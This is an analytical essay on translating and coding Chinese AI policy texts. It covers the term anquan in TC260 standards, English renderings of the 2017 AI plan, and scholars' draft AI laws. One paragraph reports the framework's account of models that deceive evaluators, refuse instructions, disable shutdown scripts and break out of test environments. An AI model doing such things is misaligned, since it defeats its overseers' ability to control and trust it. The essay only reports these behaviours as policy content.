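CSET explains in a translator's note that it made the change because it believes the drafters are mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems (safety) rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage (security). This describes much of the text fairly well, including the provisions on inaccurate answers, but it fits other parts badly. For example, providers must take measures such as suspending service when a user enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day, which is a defence against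 deliberate abuse. CSET's explanation also leaves out political security. A chatbot's criticism of one-party rule can count as a risk to *anquan* even if the chatbot has not malfunctioned and nobody has attacked it.

CSET used "safety" in most places and "security" where the subject seemed to call for it, as in "supply chain security". It was more flexible when translating a scholars' draft of an AI law, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). According to a note in that translation, the translator chose between the two words case by case. As a result, Article 7 obliges developers to ensure the "safety and reliability" of AI products, while Article 8 refers to their obligation to protect "AI security". Because the translator chose these nouns, the difference is not evidence that the drafters had faults in mind in one article and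 attackers in the other, though an English reader could reasonably think so.

Choosing between "safety" and "security" case by case produces more natural English but hides that two passages share a Chinese term. Using one English word throughout shows the connection but makes some sentences odd. Either policy is defensible, but a researcher who compares texts translated under different policies may find contrasts in vocabulary that aren't in the Chinese originals.

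### What the standard requires

TC260 wrote the standard to support the Interim Measures on generative AI. Companies that file a service with the regulator are supposed to assess it against the requirements and submit a report. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups, and the standard sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group of risks | Risks | Questions per risk | Minimum questions |
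|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable output in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | **31** | | **1,130** |

The core socialist values are the Party's official list of virtues. The group under that heading includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the image of the state and separatism. It also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which many governments restrict, so a coder who labels the whole group "political censorship" overgeneralizes.

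Developers are to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it at least once a month. The minimums in the table add up to only 1,130 questions, three quarters of which concern core socialist values or discrimination. Developers can distribute the other 870 as they like. To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 or more questions. Assessors check the answers by hand, with keywords and with automatic classifiers.

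The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it should answer. The bank of questions it should answer includes some about China's political system, ethnic groups and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse all political questions.

A coder interested in legal force needs to look at the verbs. In CSET's English translation, a provider "shall" have a comprehensive question bank, but the figure of 2,000 questions and the monthly update come with "should". The standard classes "should" provisions as recommendations, so the bank's size and update schedule do not affect the overall result of an assessment.

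The China Media Project, a research group, examined sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped to write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as harm to national unity. The group then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and replied with statements about the government's work. Alibaba's Qwen recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. The group asked only a few questions of three models, and older censorship rules could have produced the same answers. But the findings make it hard to read *anquan* in this standard as accident prevention alone.

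### One clause, two codes

The training provision in Clause 6 of the standard requires developers to make the *anquan* of generated content one of the main indicators for judging a model's output. A codebook might define "safety" as preventing accidents and errors, and "security" as protection against attackers and threats to the state.

| What the coder reads | Likely interpretation | Code |
|---|---|---|
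| "Safety of generated content", as in CSET's translation | The model should avoid harmful mistakes, such as wrong medical advice | Safety |
| "Security of generated content", following TC260's English title | The output should not leak data or help an attacker | Security |
| *Anquan*, read together with the appendix | The output should contain none of the 31 listed risks | Several: political content, discrimination, privacy, reliability |

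The appendix settles what the word means here, because TC260 defines a passing sample as one that contains none of the 31 risks. Most of those risks fit neither "safety" nor "security" well. Two coders who both used CSET's translation would probably still agree on "safety".

A better codebook would classify clauses by the harm their drafters want to prevent. The clause would then receive a code for political content, which neither "safety" nor "security" suggests, and codes for discrimination and privacy, which American documents also address. Researchers using these codes could find real common ground with American documents in one part of the standard and a real difference in another.

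### Why the version matters

TC260 published a first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, in October 2023. Its general provisions remind providers of their other legal duties on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The February 2024 document adds a sentence there telling providers to attend to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The sentence also tells them to watch for the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

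The committee then turned the document into a national standard, with a draft in May 2024 and a final version in 2025. The sentence on weapons appears to have been removed. CSET summarises the May draft as addressing some cybersecurity concerns but mainly aiming to stop output that the Party finds objectionable, and its summary does not mention weapons. A summary is weak evidence of an omission, so researchers who rely on the removal should confirm it in the full Chinese text.

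Anyone coding for concern about biological weapons would find nothing in the general provisions of October 2023 but a clear statement in the February 2024 text. Siddiqui and colleagues gathered their documents in April 2024, when the February text was the latest. If they had repeated the search that summer, they could have mistaken the May draft for the current version and coded a different answer.

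TC260 was still concerned about weapons in September 2024, when it put a longer passage on them into its AI Safety Governance Framework. But the concern now carried less force, because it had moved from a text that companies use in their filings to one that is purely advisory. A researcher has to follow both documents to see this change.

Smaller edits can change a code too. The 2023 draft states that generated content "shall not contain erroneous content", while the 2024 document calls for technical measures to reduce errors. A coder would record the first as an absolute duty and the second as a duty to try. The 2024 text also added an assessment of the supply chain for chips and software, which moves the whole document somewhat towards "security".

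English sources differ on the date of the final standard. CSET gives April 2025, with publication two months later, and the China Media Project gives March. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. Like the earlier version, it has 31 risks and a bank of 2,000 questions, so the two are easy to confuse. The China Media Project translates the heading of the risk list as "Main Safety and Security Risks", whereas CSET used "Main Safety Risks" for the earlier version.

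Researchers may have to code the draft of a Chinese standard because the final text is not public. CSET reports that China's standards body often delays publishing the full text of new generative AI standards for months. In December 2025, CSET had still not found public copies of two related standards, on training data and data annotation, that China had finalised in April.

### The framework's English and its Chinese

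In September 2024 the same committee used "safety" instead, in the title of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a voluntary guide to AI risks and ways of dealing with them. TC260 wrote the English version itself. Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) used "security" for the same document a day later, as did an American lawyer, Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. A search for "AI safety" in English headlines would miss both reports.

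TC260 has updated the framework every September. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the main changes in 2025. Version 1.0 divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise in its use. Version 2.0 added "derivative" risks, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, and introduced five grades of risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three groups to version 1.0, but the 2024 text has only the first two. A study of how Chinese thinking changed would therefore date the third group a year too early if it relied on that summary.

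The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, was published in Chinese and English on 14 September 2026. It adds sections on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and on embodied AI such as robots. On its contents page, the Chinese term *yansheng* is translated as "secondary" in the heading for risks but as "derivative" in the heading for remedies. A program that matched risks to remedies by their English names would therefore find no remedies for the secondary risks.

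A passage on supply chains shows how far *anquan* and "safety" can differ in meaning. The official English version translates the heading *neisheng anquan fengxian* as "Inherent safety risks of AI". TC260 lists false output, biased algorithms and poisoned data under this heading, along with the danger that certain countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. An American trade restriction therefore counts as an inherent safety risk of AI in the English version. Chinese readers would find the entry less strange because *anquan* includes security of supply. The item was already in version 1.0 under a similar heading, so it is not one translator's mistake.

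"Loss of control" also needs careful handling. In English-language AI policy, it usually means that an AI system escapes human authority. Sheehan and Singer quote version 2.0's official English on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, where the danger is that people obtain that knowledge. Version 1.0 uses the phrase for malfunctions in systems such as self-driving cars. In version 3.0, the Chinese term *shikong* (失控) covers both a single robot that fails within a group and an agent whose behaviour humans can no longer control. A coder who searched the English for "loss of control" would count passages about weapons proliferation and faulty machines as expressions of fear about rogue AI.

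The framework does include that fear, but has moved it to a different category. Version 1.0 lists it last among the "ethical risks", as the possibility that AI might "in the future" replicate itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. Version 3.0 describes models that gain access without permission, deceive evaluators or refuse instructions, and lists these behaviors under model risks, next to false output. A text box cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid what they had done during an evaluation, or broke out of a test environment and intruded into real outside systems. Coding whole documents would miss this change, because both versions would get the same mark for loss of control. Coding each passage together with its category would show that TC260 now treats part of the problem as a present technical fault.

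Official English can also make agreement look more independent than it is. Version 1.0 warns that AI could help "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" weapons of mass destruction, and then that it could automatically find and exploit software flaws to attack a wide range of targets. Both examples follow Biden's Executive Order 14110 very closely, in the same order. TC260 probably borrowed from it. If so, the match is good evidence that Chinese drafters read American policy and thought this part worth keeping, but weaker evidence that experts in the two countries separately reached the same view.

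### Domestic or foreign readers

TC260's choice of "safety" for the framework might reflect how it understands *anquan*, or a wish to join an international discussion in which "AI safety" was the usual phrase. Which explanation is more plausible depends partly on the document's intended audience. Sheehan and Singer set out the evidence about the audience for version 2.0. They argue that analysts should read it as diplomacy if it mainly addresses foreigners, but that it is more likely to reflect genuine views and lead to standards if it addresses Chinese officials and companies.

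Some of their evidence concerns relations with other countries. Version 2.0 presents its predecessor as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments. Both versions came with an official English translation, and a few passages call for international cooperation, such as sharing information about new threats.

As evidence of a domestic audience, Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 released the framework during China's own Cybersecurity Week. China presented a different document, on spreading the use of AI, at the UN General Assembly a week later. They also point to the Chinese standards that followed the first version. They conclude that the framework is primarily for domestic readers, and that abroad it serves as an example of a Chinese approach.

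The record of new standards is their best evidence, because it shows what Chinese institutions did with the text. The place of release is weaker evidence, because an agency may launch a document at its own annual event out of habit. The English translation proves little either way, since it takes little effort to make and officials can still follow the Chinese text.

Version 3.0 fits their conclusion, though it offers slightly more for foreign readers. TC260 again chose Cybersecurity Week for the launch, this time in Jinan. According to the official announcement on Xinhua's website, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), TC260 drafted it under the CAC's guidance with state research bodies and companies. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow even though it is not mandatory.

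*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the Chinese state radio outlet 央广网, covers mostly domestic matters. In it, an official from a CAC technical centre points to gaps in testing for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components. A researcher at a state institute explains how companies' own assessments would combine with outside checks and spot checks by regulators, and calls the framework a practical reference for the world. The framework itself promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization and proposes work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks.

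The opening principle addresses both audiences. It commits TC260 to a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", in the English of version 1.0, and version 3.0 keeps the Chinese phrase. The phrase comes from Chinese foreign policy. *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (Liu and Xu, 2025), an article on China's approach to global AI governance, bases its account of AI *anquan* on the same four adjectives, and its subject is world peace and relations between states. A document with "AI Safety" on its cover therefore begins with a doctrine of international security, and the Chinese text uses *anquan* for both safety and security.

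If the domestic reading is right, coders should work from the Chinese text, because the officials who turn the framework into standards will use that text too. The English version is still useful as evidence of how TC260 wants foreigners to understand the framework.

### English usage also changes

American officials have meanwhile moved away from "safety". Biden's 2023 order had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title, while the title of Trump's June 2026 order has only "Security". The US AI Safety Institute was renamed CAISI, which dropped "Safety" from the name, although it still tests models. Vice President Vance's remark about "hand-wringing" suggests that the word had come to represent a policy the new administration rejected. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

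A translator who follows current usage will carry these changes into Chinese texts. If one translator wrote "safety" for *anquan* in 2023 and another wrote "security" in 2026, a word count would show China's language changing along with Washington's, even if Chinese officials had repeated the same sentence for three years. The count would also show a sharper American shift than the tests of models justify. A study that covers several years should choose one translation of *anquan* in advance and use it in every text, including those with an official translation.

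### Working remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep the Chinese term in the data next to each code, with enough information for someone else to repeat the decision. For the clause on generated content, an entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text and version | TC260 technical document, 29 February 2024, clause 6 |
| Chinese term | 安全 |
| English rendering | "Safety" (CSET) |
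| Harm to prevent | Output containing any of the 31 listed risks |
| Possible cause | The model itself, or a user who provokes it |
| Who or what suffers | The state, social groups, individuals, companies |
| Codes | Safety; political security |

A reader who disagrees with the codes can change them without going back to the original document. The fields on cause and harm also work for American texts, where "safety" and "security" overlap more than their dictionary definitions do.

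Coders should be allowed to give a passage two codes, as in this entry, if they can point to words that support each one. Otherwise they would soon mark every use of *anquan* as both, and the categories would no longer distinguish between passages. The passage on export controls, for example, supports "security" but doesn't mention accidents. With double codes, the shares of safety and security passages can add up to more than 100 percent, so the study has to report the number of passages as well as the number of codes.

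Researchers can test how much a result depends on translation by having two translators independently decide, for each passage containing *anquan*, whether "safety" or "security" is the better word. Suppose that among 100 Chinese passages both choose "safety" for 40, both choose "security" for 35, and they differ on 25. The share of passages about safety is then between 40 and 65 percent. If the American share is 50 percent, researchers cannot tell which country's share is larger. If it is 80 percent, the American share is larger whichever translator is right.

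## Two English versions of China's 2017 AI plan

Translators know that *anquan* is difficult. The difficulties in the best-known sentence of Chinese AI policy are easier to miss. They come from an ordinary adjective and from the choice between "a" and "the" in English, since Chinese has no articles.

The sentence comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council completed on 8 July 2017 and released on 20 July. The Chinese text opens with a notice in which the State Council asks provincial governments and its own ministries and agencies to implement the plan conscientiously. The notice is not addressed to companies. The plan then sets targets for three dates.

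| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | In step with the world's advanced level | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level overall |
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
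| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | First system of laws and norms, and the ability to assess AI *anquan* | A more complete system |

Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) compared the first industry target with an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017, which implied tenfold growth in about three years.

By 2030 China is also to become the *shijie zhuyao rengong zhineng chuangxin zhongxin* (世界主要人工智能创新中心), word for word "world main artificial intelligence innovation centre".

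### "A major centre" or "the primary centre"

The Foundation for Law and International Affairs, in *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), translates the phrase as "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy, renders it as "the world's primary AI innovation center". "Primary" clearly puts China first. "The major" is odd English because "the" suggests a single centre and "major" suggests one of several.

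Other English versions, many of them from Chinese official sources, vary even more.

| Source | Date | English for the 2030 goal |
|---|---|---|
| State Council's English website | 20 July 2017 | "a global innovation center in this field" |
| China Daily | 20 July 2017 | "an innovation center of artificial intelligence" |
| Caixin Global | 21 July 2017 | "a major center for AI innovation" |
| Xinhua | 22 July 2017 | "a major center for AI innovation" |
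| DigiChina | 1 August 2017 | "the world's primary AI innovation center" |
| Global Times | July 2024 | "the world's major AI innovation center" |
| Shenzhen government website | Undated | "the world's foremost center of AI innovation" |

In the first days after the plan's release, official English always used "a" or "an", as in the State Council's own summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), Zhang's *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* (2017), and Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). These writers probably took *zhuyao* in its ordinary sense of "major". They may instead have been toning the goal down for foreigners, especially as a vice minister told Xinhua that China did not mean to challenge the international status of certain countries. This is less likely, because the same report gives "leading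 the world in AI technology and applications" as part of the 2030 target. Later usage is less consistent. Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, chose "the world's major", while Shenzhen Government Online chose "foremost", which is stronger than DigiChina's wording.

Chinese grammar allows both readings. Chinese has no articles, its nouns usually have the same form in the singular and the plural, and *zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major". The plan uses the word in both senses. Its opening part refers to *shijie zhuyao fada guojia*, which both translations render as "the world's major developed countries", so the same two words, *shijie zhuyao*, describe a group there. But the 2025 target makes AI the *zhuyao dongli* of industrial upgrading, which both translate as "the main driving force".

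Nearby phrases also support different readings. According to the sentence that sets the 2030 goal, success will lay a foundation for China to enter the front ranks of innovative countries, which implies that other countries will be there too. The drafters could also have ranked China first explicitly, as they did when they described data and knowledge as the "first factor" (*diyi yaosu*) in economic growth. On the other hand, the lines after the 2030 goal describe China "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology", and the plan's first paragraph refers to building a first-mover advantage.

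"One of the world's main AI innovation centres" is therefore the safer translation, because it fits the parallel with "major developed countries" and adds nothing to the Chinese. "Primary" is possible, but it settles a question the drafters left open. With either translation, a coder can record an ambition to lead, because the first half of the sentence calls for a world-leading level in theory, technology and applications overall. Only the narrower claim, that China intends to be the single leading centre, depends on how *zhuyao* is translated.

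A translation that uses a more cautious word in one place can still be wrong elsewhere. The plan distinguishes *xianjin* ("advanced"), the standard for 2020, from *lingxian* ("leading"), the standard for 2030. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs loses this distinction by translating the 2030 goal for the AI industry's competitiveness as the "international advanced level". In its version, the industry joins the "international first phalanx" in 2020 but is only "advanced" in 2030, so a coder could conclude that China expected its position to decline. DigiChina correctly translates the 2030 goal as "world-leading".

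### How "dominate" entered the story

Claims about Chinese dominance predate DigiChina's translation, which used the word "primary". On 21 July 2017, eleven days before that translation was published, the South China Morning Post ran the headline "World dominance in three steps". The headline survives in a forum post, *Chinese Economics Thread*, whose author called it stupid. Caixin Global's headline the same day had China leading the world by 2025, although the article itself gave 2030 as the date for the "major center".

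The most influential paraphrase came from Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company. In November 2017 he told a Washington audience that he had read the Chinese strategy and found it simple. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said that China would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025 and "by 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI". He added that the Chinese government had said so.

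The first of the three claims is a fair summary. The second is wrong, because the 2025 target covers only some technologies and does not mention the United States. The closest match to the third is the goal of a world-leading level of competitiveness for the AI industry, which other countries' industries could share. The Washington Examiner's *Google* then carried the headline "China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence". This turned a State Council plan for the whole economy into a military one and seemed to attribute Schmidt's verb to China. A month later, CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) repeated Caixin's mistake about the date and reported that China had announced it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025.

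None of these statements needed the word "primary". It spread mainly among specialists, some of whom used it while arguing against alarm. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) quote the "primary" wording as the plan's "attention-grabbing goal" and add that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. Triolo was one of DigiChina's translators. The translators' own commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), uses "primary" in its introduction and "premier" later. In it, Creemers warns against seeing the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, since its authors were mostly concerned with problems at home such as health costs in an ageing country. CNAS's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) also uses "premier" and asks whether the ambition is credible.

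Even careful authors switch between "a" and "the", apparently without noticing. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020) gives the goal as becoming "a leading AI power" and, a few pages later, "the leading AI power". In the CORE repository's version of the paper, the reference for both statements leads to a 2015 State Council notice on big data, so a reader checking the wording would open the wrong document.

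Milder wording did not prevent alarm either. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the goal of the 2017 plan as becoming "a world leader", yet dates American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. It argues that technology and defence companies then promoted the idea of a race because it helped them win contracts and resist regulation. If so, the companies had reason to use the plan whichever translation they read.

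The word "primary" may still have made it easier to find a quotation supporting the claim that China seeks to dominate AI. A researcher could test this by collecting English articles that cite the plan, coding which translation each one quotes, and separately coding whether it makes that claim. A correlation would not prove the effect, because a writer who already believes in the threat may choose the stronger translation.

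### Whether the plan was a command

The plan, like the five-year plans, instructs officials. Even with a better translation, readers can make another common mistake and treat it as an order that the whole country then carried out. The State Council's English website calls it a "guideline", which is too weak a word because governments and ministries had to implement it. But the plan leaves companies more freedom than "command" implies. One of its four basic principles is that the market leads, with companies choosing their own technical routes and taking the main part in setting product standards.

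The final part of the plan does set out how the government will control its implementation. It puts a national leading group in charge of coordination and creates an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to promote the plan. It also calls for officials to divide up the tasks, name a responsible body for each, and hold annual and mid-term reviews. Creemers and colleagues think these arrangements reflect the ministry's own interests, because its influence had been declining.

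Many analysts saw all this as central command. Zeng quotes a 2019 report for the US Congress that said most analysts saw China's "unified, whole-of-government effort" as an advantage over the United States. Ding (2018) had already listed the "top-down and monolithic" picture as a myth in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. Ding points out that the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan appeared.

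Zeng develops the objection furthest, noting that 14 provinces had issued 20 AI plans by the end of 2016. All 14 issued more after July 2017, but Zeng regards many of these as old plans under new names, which local officials presented as a response to Beijing to attract central support. In Zeng's view, the State Council mostly adopted at national level what the provinces were already doing.

Zeng then adds up the provincial targets. Eleven provincial-level governments published a figure for the size of their core AI industry in 2020.

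| | Core AI industry in 2020, billion yuan |
|---|---|
| National target | 150 |
| Shanghai | 100 |
| Beijing, Guangdong, Sichuan and Zhejiang | 50 each |
| Six other provinces | 44 in total |
| **Eleven provincial targets together** | **344** |

Together, Shanghai and any one of the next four in the table would have met the national target of 150 billion yuan, and 20 provincial-level governments are not in the table. The provinces competed for the same companies and engineers with tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies, whereas a ministry directing the industry would have divided the target among them. One estimate that Zeng cites put the country's core industry at only 57 billion yuan in 2019.

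The dates show that provinces acted before the plan of July 2017, but not that they acted before the central government. Ding traces important parts of the plan to earlier national programmes, such as the "Internet Plus" initiative of 2015, and some of the local plans may have been responses to those. The count also depends on what a coder accepts as an AI plan. Zeng's example from Guangdong is a plan for "intelligent manufacturing", and some of the plans in the longer series date from 2009. Zeng complains that officials and companies stretch the term "AI" to get money, which could also inflate a count of early AI plans.

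The provincial totals are good evidence of poor coordination, but they do little to show that the plan lacked influence, because officials who compete to exceed a national target are paying attention to it.

### How the plan moved local governments and money

MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), by Matt Sheehan, explains how a plan can guide local officials without giving them orders. In English translation, the strategic objectives take up 530 words and the list of tasks 6,704. Sheehan compares the list, which includes smart fisheries, parcel sorting and maritime robots, to a wish list of gifts for the central government. The State Council's endorsement made AI a way for local officials seeking promotion to stand out. They could choose tasks that suited their area and support them with subsidies, public contracts or demonstration projects.

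Sheehan's examples include a development zone in Nanjing that put 8 billion yuan into a venture fund for AI and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved there. A district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras. Sheehan expected tens of billions of dollars in waste and corruption. He also named exceptions that the central government directed much more closely, including AI chips and military projects.

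The weak point in this account is the link to promotion. Sheehan acknowledges that the criteria for evaluating officials are not public, so he infers the motive from the system's general design. Tianjin's fund also shows that a city could spend heavily on AI without the plan. The spending examples would be stronger evidence if they included figures for the same places before July 2017.

Central ministries followed the State Council's plan with documents of their own. The Ministry of Education told universities and local education departments that it had written its AI plan "specifically to implement" the State Council's, according to CSET's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. The industry ministry issued a three-year action plan, which DigiChina describes as one of several documents that filled in the details. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it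 Work?*, Sheehan still ranked the 2017 plan above the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of 2025, but expected those opinions to prompt a similar series of policies.

Much of the dispute arises because "top-down" can mean different things. Zeng makes a good case that Beijing did not start local AI policy and could not coordinate the results, while Sheehan makes a good case that local governments spent money on AI in response to a signal from Beijing. Both can be right, and both reject the idea of a detailed blueprint.

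More recent work divides along similar lines. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, describe the approach of central and local governments as subtle and collaborative, in contrast to accounts that leave others little room to act. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) sees planning as increasingly centralised. In its account, Xi Jinping put the 2017 plan into operation at a Politburo session in 2018, and Beijing and other local governments added artificial general intelligence to their own programmes from 2020. Here the centre acts first and local governments follow, the reverse of Zeng's sequence, but the account concerns a later period and a single goal. Transformer doubts that the centre is directing even that goal, because the government has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control.

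To judge how far the plan required anyone to act, a coder has to read these later documents and record for each one who must act, what they must do and who pays. The entry for the 2030 goal itself would name provincial governments and ministries as the addressees and leave the specific action blank. The Ministry of Education's plan would get its own entry, with a reference back to the State Council's plan.

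## Draft AI laws written by Chinese scholars

The 2017 plan called for a first system of AI laws and norms by 2025. China has since issued rules for particular uses of AI, but it still has no general AI law. Foreign researchers who want to compare one with other countries' laws often use drafts by Chinese academics instead. The two they use most are the Model AI Law, from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), and a draft that seven scholars published in March 2024. Both are written like statutes, with chapters and numbered articles, but neither came from a body with the power to make law.

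### The Model AI Law

A team led by Zhou Hui released the first version of a model AI law in August 2023. Zhou is deputy director of the research office for cyber and information law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution. DigiChina published the English text, a guest translation organised by Concordia AI, as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

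The draft's main tool is a "negative list" of AI products and services. A new National AI Office would oversee AI and lead the drafting of the list. It would weigh how much a product matters to the economy and society and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, altered or stole it. A company would need a permit before developing or offering anything on the list, but only a filing for products not on it. Permit applicants would have to be legal entities established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, specialist safety staff and emergency procedures. Officials would have ten working days for a preliminary check and then 45 days to decide, which they could extend by ten.

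The draft allows products on its "negative list" with a permit, but the term is easy to misread in English as a ban. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a collection of expert comments, the lawyer Hunter Dorwart points out that the draft contains no list of prohibited applications. In the same collection, the writer Johanna Costigan describes the negative list as a list of firms and services that are off-limits. A coder who followed Costigan would record a ban where the text proposes a licence, and so obscure one of the main contrasts in earlier research, that the United States tends to prohibit practices while China licenses systems.

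The draft does not specify what would go on the list, so readers cannot tell how strict the system would be. Mingli Shi, another contributor, doubts that a new office would be enough to stop regulators from fighting over jurisdiction. China's privacy law gave the CAC a coordinating role, but several agencies still supervise privacy. Shi thinks the AI office would need its own powers to investigate and enforce, and that the law would have to limit what existing agencies could do.

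The team has revised the draft twice. Version 2.0 came out on 16 April 2024. The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *The making of an Artificial Intelligence Law*, an interview with the drafters, attributes it to 20 scholars and experts. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) instead attributes it to 20 academies and universities and one company, and adds that the drafters included government advisers on AI legislation.

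*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, is dated 28 June 2025 and lists 30 authors. In their summary, they write that the new version keeps the negative list, and they highlight protection for whistleblowers and a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI. Version 2.0 already excused some providers from joint liability for copyright infringement if they labelled AI content, warned users and handled complaints, so the safe harbor was not entirely new. A study that cites "the Model AI Law" needs to give the version.

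### The draft of March 2024

Zhang and colleagues published their draft on the WeChat account of an institute at East China University of Political Science and Law. Six of the seven authors work at universities. The seventh, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. The best known is Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, who, according to Global Times, was one of two Chinese experts on the UN's advisory body on AI.

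Under their draft, existing departments would supervise AI in their own fields and a national mechanism would coordinate them, without a new regulator. The draft reserves the heaviest duties for "critical AI", which covers AI in critical information infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large models with many uses) above certain levels of computing power, parameters and scale of use. The article gives no figures for those levels.

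A provider of critical AI would have to register within seven working days after officials notified it of its status. Developers and providers would have to set up a security department, name a person responsible for it, assess the risks at least once a year and prepare an emergency plan. Regulators could carry out random inspections and commission outside audits.

| | Model AI Law, version 1.0 | Draft of March 2024 |
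|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New National AI Office | Existing departments with a coordinating mechanism |
| Main tool | Permits for products on a list | Extra duties for "critical AI" |
| Before release | Permit or filing, plus security testing | The company's own risk assessment |
| Licences | Required for everything on the list | Only where other laws or regulations require them |

In *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe the Model AI Law as centralised and precautionary and the 2024 draft as more flexible. At least four of the five are also on the author list of Model AI Law version 3.0, though their preference for flexibility suggests that they were not simply promoting it. Taking either text as a preview of Chinese law is risky, because a researcher who read only the Model AI Law would conclude that China was planning a powerful AI agency, and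 one who read only the 2024 draft would conclude that it wasn't.

### How the drafts gain official status in English

The Chinese title of the 2024 text labels it a *xuezhe jianyi gao* (学者建议稿), a draft suggested by scholars. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, translated this as "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", which sounds as if the government had written a draft and asked scholars for suggestions, when the scholars wrote it themselves. CSET's introduction strengthens that impression by calling Zhang and colleagues' text "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law" that had circulated among legal scholars. That opening sentence is misleading on its own, though a careful reader can work out what the document is because the introduction names the seven drafters and their employers.

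AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) has a clearer title, but the entry lists its status as "Proposed 2024-03-16" and attributes the proposal to "an authority not tracked by name". It also warns that the document is not yet enacted and is subject to change. This description would suit a bill before a legislature, but the "authority" is a group of seven people, and 16 March is the date of a WeChat post. A researcher who filtered the archive by status could easily group the draft with bills before Congress.

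AGORA's copy also differs slightly from the translation CSET published as a PDF, although AGORA credits CSET for the text. Article 8 refers to the obligation to protect "AI security" in the PDF, but "AI safety and security" in AGORA's copy. "Security" and "safety and security" both translate the Chinese word *anquan*. Someone coding Article 8 for safety would therefore find it only in AGORA's copy.

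An editor's note above DigiChina's translation of the Model AI Law calls the text an "unofficial scholars' draft", and the accompanying DigiChina forum describes the draft's connection with any eventual law as uncertain. News reports are often less careful. MLex called version 2.0 a proposal for China's "pending" AI law, though no bill was before the legislature. Drafters can add to the confusion too. Zhang Linghan, one of the seven people who wrote the 2024 draft, told Global Times that it showed China's "proposition and wisdom" in AI governance, which makes it sound like a national position.

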